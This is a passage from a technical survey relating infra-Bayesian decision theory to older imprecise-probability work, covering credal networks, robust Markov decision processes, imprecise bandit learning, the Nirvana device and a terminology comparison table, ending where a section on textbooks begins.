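Cozman considers epistemic irrelevance and epistemic independence the most intuitive concepts if credal sets must be convex. He finds strong independence the hardest to justify, because it starts from a non-convex condition and then takes the convex hull. But the choice also depends on the situation. Strong independence is reasonable for two coins in separate rooms, because nothing can adjust the second coin in response to the first result. If an opponent picks the second coin after seeing how the first landed, it is only safe to assume that the first coin is epistemically irrelevant to the second.

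Strong independence also requires the credal set to include every product of the possible marginals. If you know only that both coins always land heads or both always land tails, each of the two distributions is a product. Some definitions therefore count their convex hull as strongly independent, even though seeing one coin tells you how the other landed.

### Credal networks

A *Bayesian network* is a graph in which each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing to it. A *credal network* replaces these distributions with credal sets and uses one of the independence assumptions above. An imprecise Markov chain is a credal network whose arrows form a single line.

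Under strong independence, the probability of an event is linear in each local distribution when the others are held constant, so its minimum occurs at some combination of local vertices. The number of combinations grows very fast. For example, if a network has ten yes-or-no variables, where the first has no parents, the second has one and the others have two each, there are 1 + 2 + 32 = 35 local intervals and 2<sup>35</sup> combinations of endpoints, or about 34 billion.

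Better algorithms avoid listing them all, but exact inference is NP-hard in general, as it is for Bayesian networks. Under strong independence, it is NP-hard even for some networks without loops, where Bayesian inference is fast. The efficient recursion for chains therefore doesn't carry over to networks in general.

### Robust decision processes

A *Markov decision process* adds actions and rewards to a Markov chain. In each state *s* the agent chooses an action *a*, moves to a next state *s*′ with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*, and receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ < 1. A *robust* decision process replaces the transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, and the agent maximises the lowest expected total discounted reward over that set.

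De Cooman and colleagues trace the study of imprecision in such processes to Satia and Lave in 1973. In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to solve the robust problem by dynamic programming when each state and action has its own credal set $P_{s,a}$. The value of each state then satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\,].$$

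The inner minimum is a lower transition operator with rewards added. Because γ is below 1, applying the right-hand side to any two candidate solutions shrinks the difference between them, so applying it repeatedly converges to the only solution.

Suppose the machine earns 1 in each step that it starts in working order and nothing when broken, with γ = 0.9. When it is broken, you can wait, as before, or pay 0.4 for a repair that works with probability exactly 1/2. Starting from a broken machine, always waiting guarantees a value of 3.27 and always repairing guarantees 3.68, so the robust choice is to repair. If you used the midpoints of the intervals, 0.8 and 0.3, waiting would be worth 4.91 and repairing 4.63, so you would wait.

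### Why dynamic programming needs rectangularity

The equation performs each minimisation separately. This is correct if the set of transition probabilities is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action, which is called *(s, a)-rectangularity*. A weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, requires separate sets only for different states, so the probabilities for two actions in the same state may constrain each other.

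*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example. From the start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability *p* and action 2 with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* can be anything from 0 to 1. If the same *p* applies to both actions, choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees a probability of 1/2 of reaching the good state. If each action has its own *p*, the guaranteed probability is 0 with or without the coin. Because randomizing can help under s-rectangularity, the minimum in the Bellman equation must then be taken after the agent chooses its action probabilities.

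Connections between different states cause a worse problem. In the earlier bet that the machine works for one more step and then breaks, *p* is fixed. Working backwards, the recursion uses *p* = 0.9 for the second step and *p* = 0.7 for the first, which gives 0.07. No single *p* produces this value, and the correct answer is 0.09. In general, the recursion finds the value for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. This value is a valid guarantee, but it may be too low.

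In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove that rectangular sets are the only ones for which dynamic programming always evaluates policies correctly. Some other sets work if rewards don't depend on the next state. In one such model, every transition distribution is a mixture of a few shared factors that can vary independently. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that dynamic programming then gives the same values as for a rectangular set, so the more realistic description doesn't make the evaluation less cautious.

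Without any condition on the set, even finding the worst case for a given policy is NP-hard. The best policy may also need to remember the history, since past transitions are evidence about a fixed *p*. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes how weaker forms of rectangularity make the guarantees less conservative but the problems harder. Rectangularity is therefore convenient to assume, but the assumption is justified only if the unknown probabilities can vary separately.

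### Infrakernels and semidirect products

An *infrakernel* maps each input to an infradistribution over outputs. It is *crisp* if these infradistributions are all credal sets. The machine's transition rule is a crisp infrakernel that sends *a* to the interval [0.7, 0.9] and *b* to [0.2, 0.4]. A crisp infrakernel from state-action pairs to next states is the transition rule of an (s, a)-rectangular robust decision process.

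The *semidirect product* joins an infradistribution over a first variable *x* with an infrakernel *K* for a second variable. If *h* is the functional for *x*, the value of a gamble on both is

$$(h\ltimes K)(f)=h\big(x\mapsto K(x)(f(x,\cdot))\big).$$

For credal sets, this is the law of iterated lower expectations for a two-level tree. If *f* depends only on the second variable, the inner step is the lower transition operator. Suppose the probability that the machine is working at the start is between 0.5 and 0.6. A bet that it works at the next step has a lower expectation of 0.7 if it starts out working and 0.2 if it doesn't. The starting probability of 0.5 gives the lowest value, so the bet's lower expectation now is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

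If *K* gives the same infradistribution for every *x*, the formula defines a product of two infradistributions, but the order matters. In the two-coin example, the cancelled bet is worth −0.24 with the first coin on the outside and 0 with the second coin on the outside, as in the two irrelevance rows of the earlier table. The product therefore reproduces epistemic irrelevance of the outer variable to the inner one, and does not make the coins independent in the usual, strong sense. The bet on a match is worth 0.40 in either order, but 0.48 under strong independence.

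On infinite spaces, the infra-Bayesian version requires the infrakernel to be continuous enough for the inner values to form a continuous gamble, because *h* assigns values only to continuous gambles. Outside the crisp case, its product also carries constants back through the tree. If the machine reaches a state with probability 0.7 and the a-measure there has constant 0.5, that branch contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the overall constant. The older trees have no such constants, since their local models are all credal sets.

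### Hypotheses that depend on the whole policy

A *crisp causal law* assigns to each policy a credal set over infinite histories. A set of environments generates the law. Each environment gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history of actions and observations. Running a policy in each of these environments produces that policy's credal set.

A rectangular robust decision process is a special case of a law, in which the environments include every combination of allowed transitions. In general, a law needs no states, and its environments can connect what happens in different situations. For instance, if there is one environment for each fixed *p*, the bet on the machine has a value of 0.09 under the law. The agent fixes a complete policy before looking for the worst case, so it never has to treat connected probabilities as separate.

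A map from policies to credal sets can also represent a world that depends on the policy itself, which no robust decision process can. An example is Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box, either 10 or nothing in the opaque one, and a predictor known only to be right at least 80% of the time. If the policy is to take just the opaque box, the probability that it is full is between 0.8 and 1, so the lower expectation is 8. If the policy is to take both boxes, that probability is between 0 and 0.2, so the lower expectation is 1.

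In a robust decision process for Newcomb's problem, the predictor decides whether to fill the box before the agent acts, so the transition set for that step can't depend on the agent's action. The set has to allow every probability from 0 to 1 that the box is full. Taking both boxes therefore guarantees a payoff of 1 and taking one guarantees 0, so the agent takes both.

Strictly, this hypothesis is not a causal law, because the set for each policy doesn't come from environments that react only to past actions. Infra-Bayesian researchers call the more general form *acausal* and often translate it into a causal law with a device called *Nirvana*. For a perfect predictor, the translation uses one environment for each prediction and gives the agent a fictitious reward, say 100, whenever it contradicts the prediction. Taking one box is then worth min(10, 100) = 10 and taking both is worth min(100,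 1) = 1, so the agent takes one box.

The device works only if a wrongly predicted agent gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. For example, it can fail when a driver leaves you in the desert because he predicts you won't pay him once you reach town.

For tasks with finite episodes, Appel and Kosoy treat a policy for the whole episode as one action and the resulting trajectory as one observation. Their model assigns a credal set to each such action, so the set can depend on the complete policy. They also point out that a robust decision process is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game in which one player chooses the actions and the other chooses the distributions.

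Treating each policy as a single choice takes a lot of computation. With two actions and two observations, a deterministic ten-step policy has to specify an action in 1,023 situations, so there are 2<sup>1023</sup> policies, and in general no Bellman equation lets the agent avoid comparing them. When a law isn't rectangular, the agent can also become dynamically inconsistent if it only conditions each distribution, so it has to keep the weights and constants of the infra-Bayesian update.

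## Learning when each hypothesis is a set of distributions

A robust decision process assumes that the agent already knows which credal set applies to each action. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent has to learn these sets from experience while nature picks freely within them. The older literature has little on this problem. Imprecise learning results exist for prediction. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), for example, infers a credal set from several training sets and bounds a predictor's error on new data, but its learner doesn't choose actions, so it never has to decide whether to explore.

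### Models, consistency and regret

Appel and Kosoy define a model *M* as a map from each action *a* to a credal set *M*(*a*) over observations. The reward is a known function of the action and the observation. An environment θ is *consistent* with *M*, written θ ⊨ *M*, if the distribution of the next observation after any history and action *a* lies in *M*(*a*). The environment can change between rounds and react to the agent's past behaviour. *M* is a *true model* if the real environment is consistent with it.

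Let $f^M(a)$ be the lower expectation of the reward from action *a* under *M*. The regret of an algorithm π over *T* rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\models M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-E_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big).$$

The benchmark is what the agent could guarantee if it knew *M* but not nature's choices.

Suppose actions A and B each pay 1 or 0. Under model *M*₁, A pays with probability at least 0.6 and B's probability can be anything. Under *M*₂, B pays with probability at least 0.5 and A's probability can be anything. The best guaranteed expected payoff is 0.6 under *M*₁ and 0.5 under *M*₂. If A actually pays with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.9, both models are true. An agent that always takes A averages 0.7, which is above both guarantees, so it has no regret relative to either model. The best fixed action in hindsight is B, which averages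 0.9, so by that stricter benchmark the agent loses 0.2 per round.

But always taking A isn't good enough in general. If A gives a reward with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.5, only *M*₂ is true, and the agent has to average about 0.5. It must try A often enough to notice that *M*₁ is false, then switch to B. In the long run, an agent with low regret on every model in its class averages at least the highest reward that any true model guarantees.

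The weaker benchmark is unnecessary when there are only a few actions. Algorithms for *adversarial bandits*, such as Exp3, compete with the best fixed action in hindsight, which always earns at least the guarantee. But their regret grows with the square root of the number of actions, so they don't help when there are infinitely many actions and the reward depends on them irregularly. The stricter benchmark can also be impractical in tasks with several steps. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust decision processes in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

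### Imprecise bandits

In an example from Kosoy's thesis, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of trips on the third road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips are both unknown constants. The split between beach and cinema can change unpredictably, and may even depend on the lights.

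For example, suppose the normalised total is 0.8, the third road carries 0.4, and each light has a 60-second cycle. With 30 seconds of red in each direction, Kosoy's formula gives a total waiting time of 12, however the trips split. Giving beach drivers 20 seconds of red and cinema drivers 40 produces a waiting time of 9.3 if everyone goes to the beach, but 17.3 if everyone goes to the cinema. The equal setting has the lowest worst-case waiting time. The city can learn the two constants from traffic counts, but it can't learn the split, because the split may not be stable.

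Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), handles such problems by being optimistic about hypotheses and pessimistic within them:

1. Keep a set of hypotheses that still fit the data, starting with all of them.
2. Pick the hypothesis in this set with the highest guaranteed reward, and play its best action (or "arm").
3. Repeat that arm until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially.
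4. Discard the hypotheses that don't fit the average, allowing for an error proportional to one over the square root of the number of plays. Then return to step 2.

While the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis, the agent earns roughly what that hypothesis guarantees. Because the agent chose optimistically, this is at least what the true hypothesis guarantees. If the outcomes don't fit, the set of candidate hypotheses shrinks, which can happen only a limited number of times. The agent only needs to rule out hypotheses that would lead it to earn less than the true guarantee, so it may never identify the true hypothesis.

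After *N* rounds, the regret is at most of order

$$R\,S^{-1}D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{N},$$

ignoring logarithms and a term that hardly grows with *N*. Multiplying the number of rounds by four therefore roughly halves the average regret per round. $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and $D_W$ is the number of independent linear conditions that each hypothesis places on the expected outcome. *R* measures how badly scaled the problem is.

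*S* measures how sharply the flat surface defined by those conditions cuts the boundary of the set of outcomes. When the surface is nearly tangent to the boundary, small errors can change the worst outcome a lot. For example, a horizontal line at height 0.995 cuts a disc of radius 1 in a segment that extends about 0.1 to each side, while a line at height 1 touches the disc at a single point. An error of 0.005 in the height can therefore change the worst outcome by 0.1.

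The bound also requires the conditions to be equations. The condition on the total number of trips is an equation, but "A pays with probability at least 0.6" is an inequality. This inequality caused no trouble with two actions. Kosoy gives a family of problems with infinitely many actions that approaches a problem defined by inequalities as *S* goes to 0. If *S* shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* and the actions are points on a sphere in 21 dimensions, regret grows at least as fast as *N*<sup>0.9</sup>. The exponent gets closer to 1 in higher dimensions, so inequalities can make learning extremely slow even when a few parameters describe each hypothesis.

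Other lower bounds show that regret must sometimes grow at least as fast as $D_Z\sqrt{N}$, and that any bound of this form must depend on *R*. Kosoy leaves open whether it must also depend on $D_W$.

Regret can be much smaller if there is a *gap*. Roughly, this means that when an overly optimistic hypothesis would lead the agent to a bad arm, the outcomes it allows for that arm are at least a distance *g* from those that the true hypothesis allows. The outcomes then can't fit the false hypothesis while giving an expected reward below the true guarantee. There is such a gap if, under every hypothesis, the highest expected reward of each suboptimal arm is at least *g* below the best arm's guarantee. Reward intervals of [0.6, 0.7] and [0.2, 0.4] meet this condition with *g* = 0.2, but [0.4, 0.8] and [0.3, 0.7] don't because they overlap. With a positive gap, regret grows only as ln *N*. Between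 10,000 and a million rounds, √*N* increases tenfold, while ln *N* increases by half.

### Robust decision-estimation coefficients

Appel and Kosoy (2025) develop a more general theory, based on a quantity that measures how well an agent can combine earning reward with gathering information. Let $\overline{M}$ be the agent's current estimate of how the environment behaves, and let *p* be the probabilities with which it chooses actions. One version of the *robust decision-estimation coefficient* for a class of models $\mathcal{H}$ is

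$$\min_{p}\max_{M\in\mathcal{H}}\Big(\max_a f^M(a)-E_{a\sim p}\big[f^{\overline{M}}(a)\big]-\gamma\,E_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\overline{M}(a)\to M(a))\big]\Big).$$

The first two terms give the regret if *M* is true but rewards arrive as the estimate predicts. The last term, weighted by γ, subtracts the information that would count against *M*. $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how different two distributions are. The arrow marks a one-directional version of it, which is zero whenever the estimate lies inside *M*'s credal set, because nature could then produce the observations the estimate predicts without violating *M*.

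In the two-action example, suppose the agent estimates that A gives a reward with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.5. If it always takes B, it learns nothing about *M*₁, under which it could get 0.6. Each try of A lowers expected reward by 0.1, but the squared distance from 0.4 to the nearest probability that *M*₁ allows, 0.6, is about 0.02. With γ = 100, the best compromise is to take A about 5% of the time, which gives a coefficient of about 0.005.

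The algorithm that Appel and Kosoy adapt, Estimations to Decisions, alternates between updating the estimate and choosing the best *p*. Its regret bound uses a related coefficient, found by adding a penalty of γε² and then choosing the best γ, where ε² is the estimation error per round. For the estimate in the example, this coefficient is about 1.4ε. If that rate held for every estimate, and ε shrank as 1/√*T*, total regret would grow as √*T*.

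The estimates come from a simulated prediction market instead of Bayes' rule. Each model has a bettor who bets against the market's prediction when that prediction falls outside the model's credal set. A true model's bettor would keep making money if the predictions stayed wrong, but the bettors' total wealth is fixed, so the errors must eventually become small. For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ of models, the total squared error is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$ with probability 1 − δ. This bound is close to the Bayesian result.

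The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, who profits when rewards are lower than predicted. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an action, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model, but the agent expects more reward than it gets.

This approach improves the dependence on dimension in linear bandits from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$, as in the best results for ordinary linear bandits. For robust decision processes with *S* states (a different *S* from the one above), *A* actions and episodes of length *H*, regret over *T* episodes is of order

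$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}\quad\text{instead of the earlier}\quad H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3},$$

again ignoring logarithms. The new bound is better for large *T*, but "large" can mean a lot of episodes. Appel and Kosoy attribute one of the earlier bound's factors of *H* to a different assumption about the size of rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants too, the new bound is smaller only when *T* exceeds *S*<sup>7</sup>*A*. That is about 156,000 episodes for five states and two actions, and 40 million for ten states and four actions.

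The general upper and lower bounds are also far apart. If the coefficient shrinks as √ε, the upper bound is of order *T*<sup>3/4</sup> (ignoring the contribution from estimation) and the lower bound *T*<sup>1/2</sup>. The bounds still determine whether a class is learnable at some rate *T<sup>q</sup>* with *q* < 1, provided the agent can estimate the models well enough.

### Which problems a computer can solve efficiently

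Neither the thesis nor the 2025 paper gives an efficient algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, from October 2026, gives one for a special case of Kosoy's bandits. In this case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis fixes some linear combinations of the expected outcome and the arm. The algorithm summarises what it has learned in an ellipsoid and enlarges the ellipsoid when an arm's average outcome falls too far outside it.

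A first version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. The final version stops early when the outcomes are surprising enough, which reduces regret to order √*T*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a drop from about 10,000 to 1,000 over a million rounds. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the researchers' notes.

Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, make the problem NP-hard. Kosoy's framework uses a simplex to represent a finite list of possible outcomes. With a simplex, it is hard to find the best arm even if the true hypothesis is known. Learning can be hard even where that step is easy. The paper leaves efficient learning in Appel and Kosoy's wider setting as an open problem. So for most of the problems that motivate infra-Bayesianism, the guarantees show how much data is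 enough, but not that an agent could do the computation.

### Learnability and priors over laws

For hypotheses that depend on a whole policy, the definitions are similar. The sources state them with losses and upper expectations. In terms of rewards, the regret of a policy π under a crisp causal law Λ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda)=\max_{\pi'}\underline{E}_{\Lambda(\pi')}(r)-\underline{E}_{\Lambda(\pi)}(r),$$

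where *r* is the normalised discounted reward over the whole history. Given a prior over laws, the *infra-regret* is the average of these regrets, weighted by the prior. In these terms, a class of laws is *learnable* if some choice of policy for each discount factor makes the regret under every law go to 0 as that factor approaches 1.

Some classes aren't learnable. Suppose the agent's first action fixes its reward forever. Under one law, "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0, while under another the rewards are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first, its regret is 1 under one of the two laws.

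If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every law positive weight, policies that maximise the prior-weighted lower expectation learn the class. These policies have the lowest possible infra-regret, which must go to 0 because some policies learn every law. Each law's regret is at most the infra-regret divided by that law's weight, so it also goes to 0. For example, if the infra-regret is 0.0001, a law with weight 0.01 has regret at most 0.01.

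One objection to this definition is that it treats two kinds of uncertainty differently, since the agent assigns probabilities to laws but not to the environments within a law. If the true environment is too complex for the agent to describe, it is unclear what it means to assign probabilities to incomplete descriptions of it. The problem is worse in the two-action example, where *M*₁ and *M*₂ can both be true, so their weights can't be the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives.

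Infra-Bayesian researchers reply that the prior is optional. Their regret bounds mostly hold for every hypothesis in a class, without any weights, and an agent could also use a credal set of priors over laws. They also describe how one could construct a prior, by starting with one that favours simple but intractable hypotheses, then replacing each hypothesis with a tractable law that contains it and giving the law the same weight.

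Their most convincing reply is that the weights set priorities for learning. Complex hypotheses take longer to learn, so no single bound can cover hypotheses of unlimited complexity, and a prior allows more regret on the complex ones. This interpretation works even when several laws are true, because it doesn't treat the weights as probabilities of being right. The choice of weights therefore needs its own justification, since the weights affect how the agent behaves before it has learned much.

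## Translating infra-Bayesian terms into older ones

Infra-Bayesian papers rename familiar objects from the theory of credal sets and use a few of its terms differently. The table compares the main terms when there are finitely many outcomes. "General case" means that the infra-Bayesian object includes the older one as a special case.

| Infra-Bayesian term | Nearest older term | Verdict | Reason |
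|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp infradistribution | Credal set, or coherent lower prevision | Same object | Every minimal point has weight 1 and constant 0, which leaves a lowest expectation. |
| Infradistribution | Coherent lower prevision | General case | It need not be positively homogeneous, superadditive or constant-additive. |
| Sharp infradistribution | Vacuous model on a subset of outcomes | Same object | The point mass on the subset's lowest-paying outcome attains the minimum. |
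| C-additive infradistribution | Centered convex prevision | Same object | Every minimal point has weight 1, and the smallest constant is 0. |
| Homogeneous infradistribution | Credal set | General case | All constants are 0, but the weights can exceed 1. |
| Cohomogeneous infradistribution | Credal set | General case | Weight and constant sum to 1, but the weight can be below 1. |
| A-measure | Distribution with a penalty, as in variational preferences | General case | The older version always has weight 1. |
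| Mixture of infradistributions | Weighted average of lower previsions | General case | For credal sets, choosing the worst member of each set minimises the average. |
| Murphy | The minimum over a credal set, or "nature" in robust control | Same object | Murphy's choice is a distribution that attains the lower expectation. |
| Infrakernel | One local credal set for each input | General case | Crisp infrakernels are exactly these families of credal sets. |
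| Semidirect product | Iterated lower expectation, which Walley calls marginal extension | General case | For credal sets the two formulas are identical. |
| Update relative to *g* | Updating with a fixed payoff outside the event | Same rule | Both rank *f* by the earlier value of "*f* on the event, *g* elsewhere". |
| Crisp causal law | Rectangular robust decision process | General case | A law needs no states, and its environments can connect different situations. |
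| Belief function (2020) | Shafer's belief function | Same word, different thing | One takes policies as inputs and the other takes events. |
| Nirvana | None | No older counterpart | It corresponds to an empty credal set, which the older theory rejects. |

"Same object" needs a qualification when there are infinitely many outcomes, because infradistributions assign values only to continuous gambles and the theory excludes some credal sets, such as the vacuous one on the integers.

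### Sharp, homogeneous and cohomogeneous beliefs

A sharp infradistribution assigns each gamble its lowest payoff on some compact set *C* of outcomes. If *C* contains *a* and *b* but not *c*, the gamble (10, 4, 0) is worth 4, because every distribution on *a* and *b* gives it an expectation of at least 4, and the point mass on *b* gives exactly 4. The hypothesis that every other bit is 0 is also sharp, because it allows every distribution over the sequences that satisfy it. You can't make a sharp infradistribution by averaging two different credal sets, just as you can't make a point mass by averaging two different distributions.

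For the three-colour urn, the posterior after "not yellow" is homogeneous if yellow would have paid 0 and cohomogeneous if it would have paid 1. If yellow would have paid 1/2, the posterior is neither, because one extreme point has weight 1/2 and constant 1/2, and the other has weight 3/2 and constant 0.

Cohomogeneity is homogeneity for losses. If payoffs are 1 minus a loss ℓ, an a-measure with distribution μ, weight λ and constant 1 − λ has the value

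$$\lambda E_\mu(1-\ell)+1-\lambda = 1-\lambda E_\mu(\ell).$$

The constant has disappeared, and the lowest value is 1 minus the highest weighted expected loss.

Setting *g* = 1 gives Dempster's rule for bets on events. Appel considers this more sensible than *g* = 0 for an agent that doesn't care what happens outside the event. The distributions that made the evidence least likely tend to determine the values when *g* = 0, and those that made it most likely tend to do so when *g* = 1. Economists disagree about whether the second tendency is an advantage. Heyen describes maximum-likelihood updating as the form the Dempster-Shafer rule takes for sets of priors, and uses a two-urn example to argue that it has unintuitive features.

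### False friends

"Belief function" is the term most likely to mislead. Shafer's belief functions assign a number to each event. In the 2020 post *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a belief function assigns to each policy a set of a-measures over the histories the policy can produce. Both meanings can come up in one discussion of updating, because economists such as Pires associate Shafer's belief functions with the Dempster-Shafer rule, which is a special case of the infra-Bayesian update. Gelb's later sequence instead uses "causal law", which is narrower because the 2020 term also covered acausal hypotheses, under which the world can depend directly on the agent's policy.

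"Sharp" has almost the opposite meaning in infra-Bayesianism. Philosophers call a probability sharp when it is a single number. A sharp infradistribution is defined by a set of outcomes, and it is as imprecise as possible about which of them will occur, unless the set has only one member.

The 2020 posts also define the "probability" of an event relative to a payoff *g* outside it as the factor *h*(1, *g*) − *h*(0, *g*) from the update rule. For "not yellow" in the urn, this is 1/3 if yellow pays 0, 2/3 if yellow pays 1/2, and 1 if yellow pays 1. The values 1/3 and 1 are the event's lower and upper probabilities, but 2/3 is neither. Appel suggests reading such numbers as how much the agent cares about what happens inside the event.

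A "direct product" of two infradistributions doesn't make the variables strongly independent, and the result can depend on the order of the two infradistributions. The meaning of "supremum" depends on how infradistributions are ordered. Appel orders them by how informative they are, so the supremum of two credal sets is their intersection. Kosoy preferred to order them by size, which makes the intersection the infimum.

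### The Nirvana device

The Nirvana device uses one ordinary environment for each policy a predictor might expect, and rewards the agent for contradicting the prediction. In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, Nirvana is an imaginary observation that ends the history and counts as infinite reward, so reaching it is never the worst case.

The Nirvana reward has to be very large. Suppose a transparent box contains $100 if a predictor expects you to take only that box on seeing it full, and is otherwise empty. A second box contains $1, and the predictor errs 1% of the time. You plan to take only the first box if it is full, and both if it is empty. In the environment with the correct prediction, this plan is worth $99.01. In the environment with the wrong prediction, the box is full only 1% of the time, but you then reach Nirvana, so the plan's value is infinite and its worst case is $99.01.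 Always taking both boxes is worth only $2. But if Nirvana paid $101, the highest real payoff in the game, the first plan would be worth only 0.99 + 1.01 = $2 in the environment with the wrong prediction, and you would have no reason to prefer it.

If the predictor never errs, even an infinite reward fails, as it does for the driver in the desert, because you never see the full box and so can't prove the prediction wrong. The post fixes this by counting even an infinitely small chance of Nirvana. Kosoy explained on AXRP that the problem doesn't arise if the prediction is about what you do when the box is empty, because you can then contradict a predictor that wrongly shows you an empty box.

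Kosoy also described a less arbitrary version, in which contradicting the prediction leads to an empty credal set. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so nobody has to stipulate an infinite reward. The same arithmetic appears in Walley's older theory, where prices that incur a sure loss have an empty credal set and natural extension then gives every gamble an infinite price. Walley treats this as an error in the prices, whereas Kosoy uses it to represent an event that cannot happen.

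### How the vocabulary changed

The 2020 posts used their own terms for almost everything. In a note later added to their introduction, Diffractor and Vanessa call its notation obsolete and recommend Gelb's sequence, which uses "credal set" for the crisp case.

By 2024 the older terms appeared in infra-Bayesian definitions. The abstract of Kosoy's thesis describes each option by an unknown "credal set" and defines regret by a "lower prevision". The thesis also mentions "non-unique prior", a term from economics. Murphy is now called an "opponent", which Kosoy describes as just a mathematical representation of aversion to Knightian uncertainty.

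In 2025, Appel and Kosoy called a non-empty credal set an "imprecise belief" and noted that their setting can be seen as decision-making with imprecise probability. They kept the symbol □*X* from the earlier posts but used it only for the credal sets, whereas in 2020 it had stood for all infradistributions on *X*.

The mathematical objects changed along with the terminology. The learning results in the thesis and the 2025 paper need only credal sets, for which older names already existed. Kosoy has written that it is unclear which infradistributions the theory will need. The work on learning pointed to an even narrower class than credal sets, while infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory to agents that are part of the physical world, seemed to work better with cohomogeneous infradistributions. Some of the 2020 vocabulary may therefore remain necessary.

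### What Kosoy and Appel say they owe to earlier work

Kosoy and Appel learned about imprecise probability and Peng's nonlinear expectations only after devising their own version, Appel wrote in 2020. Kosoy gave a slightly different account on AXRP, describing the theory as built on imprecise probability, but said that at the time Kosoy had not read much about the subject and had probably just heard the general idea. Both accounts can be true if Kosoy knew that people used sets of distributions but neither of them knew the theorems.

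The table makes independent discovery plausible, because anyone who takes minimums over sets of distributions will soon arrive at closed convex sets and concave functionals. Appel didn't claim that the mathematics of these sets was new, and expected that someone had already proved more general versions of the first three theorems about them.

Appel claimed two innovations: attaching extra data to the distributions so that updating is dynamically consistent, and the treatment of environments and reinforcement learning. The first claim is too broad if it includes the update rule, since Kosoy later credited an equivalent rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. The table also lists precedents for the constants, so the new part is combining weights and constants in one posterior.

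Kosoy called the connection between imprecise probability and reinforcement learning "our main novelty". This claim also needs qualifying, because robust decision processes had combined credal sets with sequences of actions for decades, and Appel and Kosoy describe such processes as the basis of their approach. They say that most reinforcement learning research on these processes assumes that each credal set is a ball around a central distribution and that the agent trains on the central distributions, like a robot that learns in a simulator before entering a slightly different real world. Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions, so their agent has to learn while nature is already choosing freely.

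Even this had a partial precedent, as Kosoy has pointed out that a 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues on learning in zero-sum games can be read as giving a regret bound for infra-Bayesian decision processes. The claim of novelty is strongest for hypotheses about whole policies. For these, the table lists a causal law that goes beyond robust decision processes and a Nirvana device that has no older counterpart.

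### A 2020 definition in older terms

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* defines a hypothesis as a belief function that meets nine conditions, and a causal hypothesis as one that also meets a tenth. Most of the definition becomes simple if every a-measure is an ordinary distribution, with weight 1 and constant 0, and no history ends in Nirvana. Below, "plan" replaces the post's term "partial policy", which means a policy that may leave later actions unspecified.

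| Line of the definition | Translation |
|---|---|
| A belief function maps each partial policy to a set of a-measures over its outcomes | Each plan has a set of distributions over the histories it can lead to |
| 1. Nirvana-free nonemptiness | The set is not empty, so the prices it implies avoid sure loss |
| 2. Closure | The set contains its limits |
| 3. Convexity | The set contains its averages, so it is a credal set |
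| 4. Upper completeness | Add every a-measure that leaves all lower expectations unchanged |
| 5. Bounded minimals | Automatic, since all weights are 1 and all constants are 0 |
| 6. Normalisation | Automatic, since a certain 0 is worth 0 and a certain 1 is worth 1 |
| 7. Consistency | The credal sets for short plans are the closed convex hulls of the marginals from complete plans that extend them, and the sets for finite plans determine those for infinite ones |
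| 8. Extreme point condition | Follows from condition 7 when there is no Nirvana |
| 9. Hausdorff continuity | Changing a plan only in the distant future barely changes its credal set |
| Causality | Every distribution in the sets comes from running a plan in some environment, and that environment's distributions for all other plans are in their sets too |

"Consistency" here is a condition on marginals and has nothing to do with sure loss. Condition 9 restricts how far ahead a predictor can look. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, it allows a predictor that fills today's box if you will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. It excludes one that requires you to take one box forever, because a change to your plan for any future round, however distant, could then empty today's box.

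If you start from a closed convex set of environments, conditions 7 and 9 also hold automatically. Two plans that agree for the first thousand steps produce the same probabilities for those steps in every environment, and closure covers the limits for infinite plans. The definition then reduces to a crisp causal law, which consists of a set of environments and the credal set that each plan produces in them.

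## Choosing textbooks, courses and communities

No single text covers what a reader of infra-Bayesian papers needs, because statisticians, engineers and philosophers wrote most of the older literature for other purposes. The topics worth learning are coherence, credal sets, decision rules, updating and some theory of processes. Most of the material on elicitation, classification and engineering can wait.

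### The main texts

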